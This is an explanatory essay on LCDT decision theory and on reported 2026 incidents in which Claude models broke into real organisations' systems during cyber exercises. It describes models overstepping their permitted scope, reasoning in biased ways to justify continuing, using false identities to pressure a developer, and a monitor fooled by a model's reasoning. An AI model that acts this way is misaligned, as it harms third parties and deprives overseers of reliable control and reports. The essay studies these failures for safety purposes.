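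The agent would also ignore harm that happens through other people's decisions. Suppose it can gain 1 by turning off an alarm light that tells a nurse when to check on a patient. The patient needs help on one night in a hundred, and a missed emergency is a loss of 1,000, so the expected value of turning off the light is 1 − 10 = −9. But the light affects the patient only through the nurse's decision, which LCDT treats as fixed, so the agent forecasts a gain of 1 and turns off the light.

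In the discussion of the post, one reader suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes its later decisions will be the same either way. The reply was that it would do this during training, when developers could correct it. The reader answered that almost any goal would lead to unacceptable side effects of this kind. Training also wouldn't reveal harmful side effects that occur only in situations the training didn't include.

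The main proposed use of LCDT is imitation, where the agent has less influence on others to overlook. The agent would predict and output what an idealised adviser, known as HCH, would say. HCH is a person who can consult simulated copies of herself, which can consult further copies. The agent's reward depends only on how well its output matches the adviser's, so it doesn't need to influence anyone. But to compute that output, it might have to simulate agents internally, and it would then assume that its adjustments to the simulation couldn't change what those agents did. One defender of LCDT accepted that this was a real concern.

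Cutting arrows can also make the forecasts inconsistent. If the agent considers burning someone's kite, it expects the kite to be gone but must still expect her to fly it as often as before. LCDT's defenders accept the inconsistency because it arises only when the agent chooses an action and doesn't affect what the agent learns.

The choice of prior in step 3 raises another difficulty. An agent that expects its later self to continue a project may begin a long plan that doesn't work through other agents, such as building a factory. If developers made it expect to do nothing after the current step, it would have no reason to begin such plans, but it would also have no reason to gather information before acting.

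### Accurate uncertainty or a chosen error

LCDT doesn't give a robot the reason to stay correctable that it has in the off-switch game. Another reader of the post imagined an agent that can't change which of two buttons a person presses but can swap what the buttons do. Disconnecting an off switch likewise changes what happens when the human presses it, but not her decision to press it. LCDT leaves that effect in the diagram, so an agent that is overconfident about U still has a reason to disconnect the switch. It would expect no benefit from hiding what it had done, which might help its developers notice.

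Adding LCDT to the off-switch robot could even make it less likely to ask the human. If she can judge a proposal only after the robot explains it, her decision depends on the explanation. LCDT removes that dependence from the robot's model, so the robot no longer assigns any value to explaining.

More accurate forecasts make the off-switch robot safer, as long as the human is competent and asking takes little effort. In LCDT, an accurate forecast of how the agent's actions will affect a person removes the protection. This happens if the diagram represents her as a network of neurons and doesn't label her as an agent, because then no arrow is cut. The agent can then gain by manipulating her. The post suggests teaching it to apply the label broadly, as people do when they treat many things as agents, though each extra label also hides more side effects from it.

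Developers can test the off-switch robot by comparing the share of its proposals that people reject with the share it expected. LCDT's forecasts are supposed to be wrong about influence, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the design is working. Developers would instead have to inspect how the agent makes decisions and which parts of its diagram it labels as agents. The post describes such inspection as a hope for a stronger version of LCDT in which the labelling problem has been solved.

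## Claude models that took real computer systems for a simulation

LCDT, by design, gives an agent a false belief about what its actions can affect. In 2026, several Claude models acted on a similar false belief that nobody had planned. They broke into the computer systems of real organisations, in most cases while reasoning that the systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic, which develops the models, published its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026.

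Anthropic had been testing the models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, the models could in fact reach the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. A different model was responsible for each incident:

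- **Claude Opus 4.7** accounted for four of the six runs. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company, and it entered the real company's systems. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** planned to publish harmful software in a public registry. It first reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the software.
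- **An internal research model**, the newest of the three, treated the systems it entered as part of the exercise for most of its run. It then noticed that its target had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

### Three separate faults

The developers gave the models false information, and Mythos 5 and the research model updated poorly on evidence against it. The choice itself was also faulty, because breaking into a system can be wrong even if the agent only suspects that the system is real.

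Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. An accurate prompt would probably have prevented these incidents, but the models could be misinformed about something else next time. Updating its beliefs better wouldn't have stopped Opus 4.7, which already knew its target was real.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the false information. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. It said the models' belief was arguably reasonable, since the prompt ruled out internet access and exercises of this kind often include realistic details. But it acknowledged that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its environment.

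### Choosing under doubt

A hypothetical example shows how a choice can be wrong even when the belief behind it is probably true. Suppose entering a system is worth 1 if the system is simulated and causes a loss of 1,000 if it is real, while stopping is worth 0. If the agent gives probability *q* to the system being real, the expected value of entering is

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*q*,

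which is positive only if *q* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should therefore stop. The cut-off depends on the stakes:

| Loss if the system is real | Enter only if *q* is below | Expected value of entering at *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | +0.45 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −4.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −49.05 |

The 5% in the last column comes from a later experiment. Anthropic's researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run up to the point where the model was preparing to publish the software, then asked it how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. It also argued that its next step was not the harmful one.

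If the loss is 1,000, even 1% is ten times the cut-off. The model also lowered its estimate without new evidence about the target, after the researchers pointed out that the estimate didn't fit its plan. An expected-value planner would have changed the plan instead. In other replays where Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of real harm, it responded to the same challenge 56% of the time by claiming to be certain there was none, and only 7% of the time by stopping or limiting its actions.

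Checking first has the same kind of value as asking the human in the off-switch game. At *q* = 5%, a perfectly reliable check that didn't reduce the payoff would let the agent enter only simulated systems. Its expected value would then be 0.95, compared with 0 for stopping.

The check has to be accurate, though. Suppose it always identifies a simulation correctly but misclassifies a real system as a simulation 75% of the time. If the agent initially assigns a 5% probability to the system being real, a result of "simulation" lowers that probability only to 3.8%. The research model tested whether its internet was real, but in 75% of replays of its deliberation it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its systems were real.

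### How the models read the evidence

On 9 September, Anthropic revised its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. It now described two faults in the models as misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the models said they believed.

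Bias is hard to establish here because some doubt about the evidence was reasonable. Suppose an agent starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that it can reach real systems, then sees ten independent clues, each three times as likely if the systems are real. The clues multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the probability to 86%. But if the agent expects simulations to be so realistic that each clue is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000. An agent that believes it is in a perfect replica of the internet can't discover its mistake from any observation. The research model came close to this belief when it decided that it was in a sealed replica.

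Anthropic showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies lacked the context of the exercise, including the claim that there was no internet access.

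The change over time is better evidence, because the original instructions stayed the same throughout the run. The researchers stopped the replay at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it said yes in up to about 88% of answers. As signs that the systems were real accumulated, the share fell to nearly zero. It rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the run's history for the second time, which suggests that the answer depended on the text in front of the model as well as on the evidence. The share also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers told the model that its answer was a private note that operators wouldn't read.

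The model's own recent actions also influenced it. A reminder not to interact with systems outside the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next decision, but only 40% of the time when the model took three turns in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It resembles the errors of sequence models that treat their own past actions as evidence, although the model may have just given less weight to an older instruction.

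Training may have contributed to this mistake, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. In a small share of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by claiming, correctly, that a website was simulated. A belief that is accurate in training can be wrong when the model acts on real systems, just as the imitation trader's forecasts failed when it made its own trades.

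Anthropic found no single cause, but it now considers one training decision a mistake. It had removed some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. In a later comparison, a version trained on more exercises of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

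### Changing the belief and watching the choice

A model that enters a real system may believe that the system is simulated, or it may not care enough whether it is real. To separate these explanations, Anthropic's researchers edited the records of the three July incidents and let the models continue from there:

| Model | What it concluded during the incident | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|
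| Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Further evidence that the target was real made no difference; a notice that access wasn't permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged the target from 69% to 23% |
| Mythos 5 | The target was simulated | Signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from 11% to 88%; it went ahead in about 45% either way |
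| Research model | The target was simulated, then real | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |

For Opus 4.7, the belief that mattered was about permission. On average, it assigned a 47% probability to the target being a real company that had agreed to take part and 25% to its being an unrelated real company. With a loss of 1,000, a 25% probability is 250 times the cut-off. Yet when the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. It apparently had the information it needed to answer correctly but seldom considered who had given permission.

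Mythos 5 behaved more like an agent whose cut-off for stopping was far too high. It went ahead when it thought its target might be real, but it abandoned its original route in every replay where a message clearly stated that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays. A more accurate probability that the target was real would have stopped it only if that probability was close to certainty.

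In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped on its own. The replays suggest that this was partly luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 400 actions 90% of the time. But if the same cause kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The model's belief about whether the situation was real clearly mattered, since it always stopped when the researchers inserted the thought that the situation was real and never did when they inserted the thought that it was simulated.

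The options available to a model also affected what it did. When the researchers added an explicit way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, the research model always used it within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so. The model then entered the systems of an unrelated third party, which it believed were part of the exercise. Stopping has a value of 0 in an expected-value calculation, but an agent can choose it only if it can stop and knows that it can.

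### A case without the misconfiguration

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident with Mythos 5 in August. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, so the error that led to the earlier incidents was absent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the developer in charge.

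Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model attacked in 83% of replays of this run, but in 13% when researchers edited its notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. Explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

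Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI also found Mythos 5 often acknowledged the harm and continued, even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. At other times, the model justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated. Three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point.

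These results make it harder to attribute the model's behavior mainly to false information from its developers. They also suggest that the timing of a correction matters, because an accurate belief prevented most attacks if the model had it before starting but hardly any if it came later.

### Controls that don't depend on belief

Outside experts mostly criticised how Anthropic had run its tests. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. He also asked who is responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio argued that security should prevent agents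 from causing unintended harm, whatever they believe about their environment.

Isolating environments is good advice because it works no matter how badly an agent updates its beliefs. Anthropic thinks the incidents it investigated in September wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, though it still wants its models to behave well when such protections fail.

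If a monitor reads an agent's reasoning, the agent's beliefs can affect what it flags. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Most of the evidence about why the models acted as they did comes from Anthropic's study of its own products, and language models graded many of the results. In September, the company announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial term of eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

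Two later METR publications deal with other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. A METR report of 5 November examined how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the incident investigation.

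### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Even an independent investigator would face the problem that different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what an observer can learn from an agent's decisions and their results. It defines a belief as any probability that follows from the agent's internal model of the world, and calls an agent grounded in an environment if that model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. It also assumes that the agent chooses whatever it expects to be best.

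Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In its training environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. For these patients, treatment A always works and treatment B works half the time. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient healthy blood pressure.

The AI has never seen how the other 60% of patients respond when their blood pressure is healthy, so its model could predict anything for them. It might expect A to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for anywhere from 20% to 80%. An observer therefore can't rule out either choice, even though the AI's forecasts were perfect in the old environment.

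Let *s* be the share of cases in the old environment where the new condition already held, and let *g* be the advantage of the better action in those cases, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. If the action doesn't affect the condition and the agent has no other information about the case, the theorem lets the observer rule out the worse action only if

*s* × *g* > 1 − *s*.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is less than the right side, 0.6. If 80% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2, so the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose B. Since *g* can't be more than 1, the observer can rule something out only if the new condition held in more than half of the original cases.

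Observing the agent in several environments where it is grounded can narrow the range of decisions it might make. But if the agent knows that something has changed and the observer doesn't know what change it has in mind, the observer can't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone how much harm an agent believes its decisions cause.

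The same reasoning applies to safety tests if the new condition is that the consequences are real. If an observer has only seen the agent act in simulations, *s* is zero, and good behaviour there guarantees nothing about behaviour with real systems. The agent won't necessarily behave badly, though. The theorem allows for every internal model that fits the data, however strange, but developers also know how they trained the agent and can examine its reasoning. Anthropic's edited replays provide further evidence, because they change what the agent sees instead of only recording what it does.

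In simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Their lower rates could mean that they are more careful, or that they recognise tests and behave well in them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

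Replays of the real incidents avoid part of this difficulty because the records contain evidence from real systems. When replays started at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. But when they started at the point where the research model had begun to engage unrelated systems, Opus 5 almost never declined. Each replay covered only one turn and followed another model's actions, so the results are a rough guide to what the newer models would do on their own.
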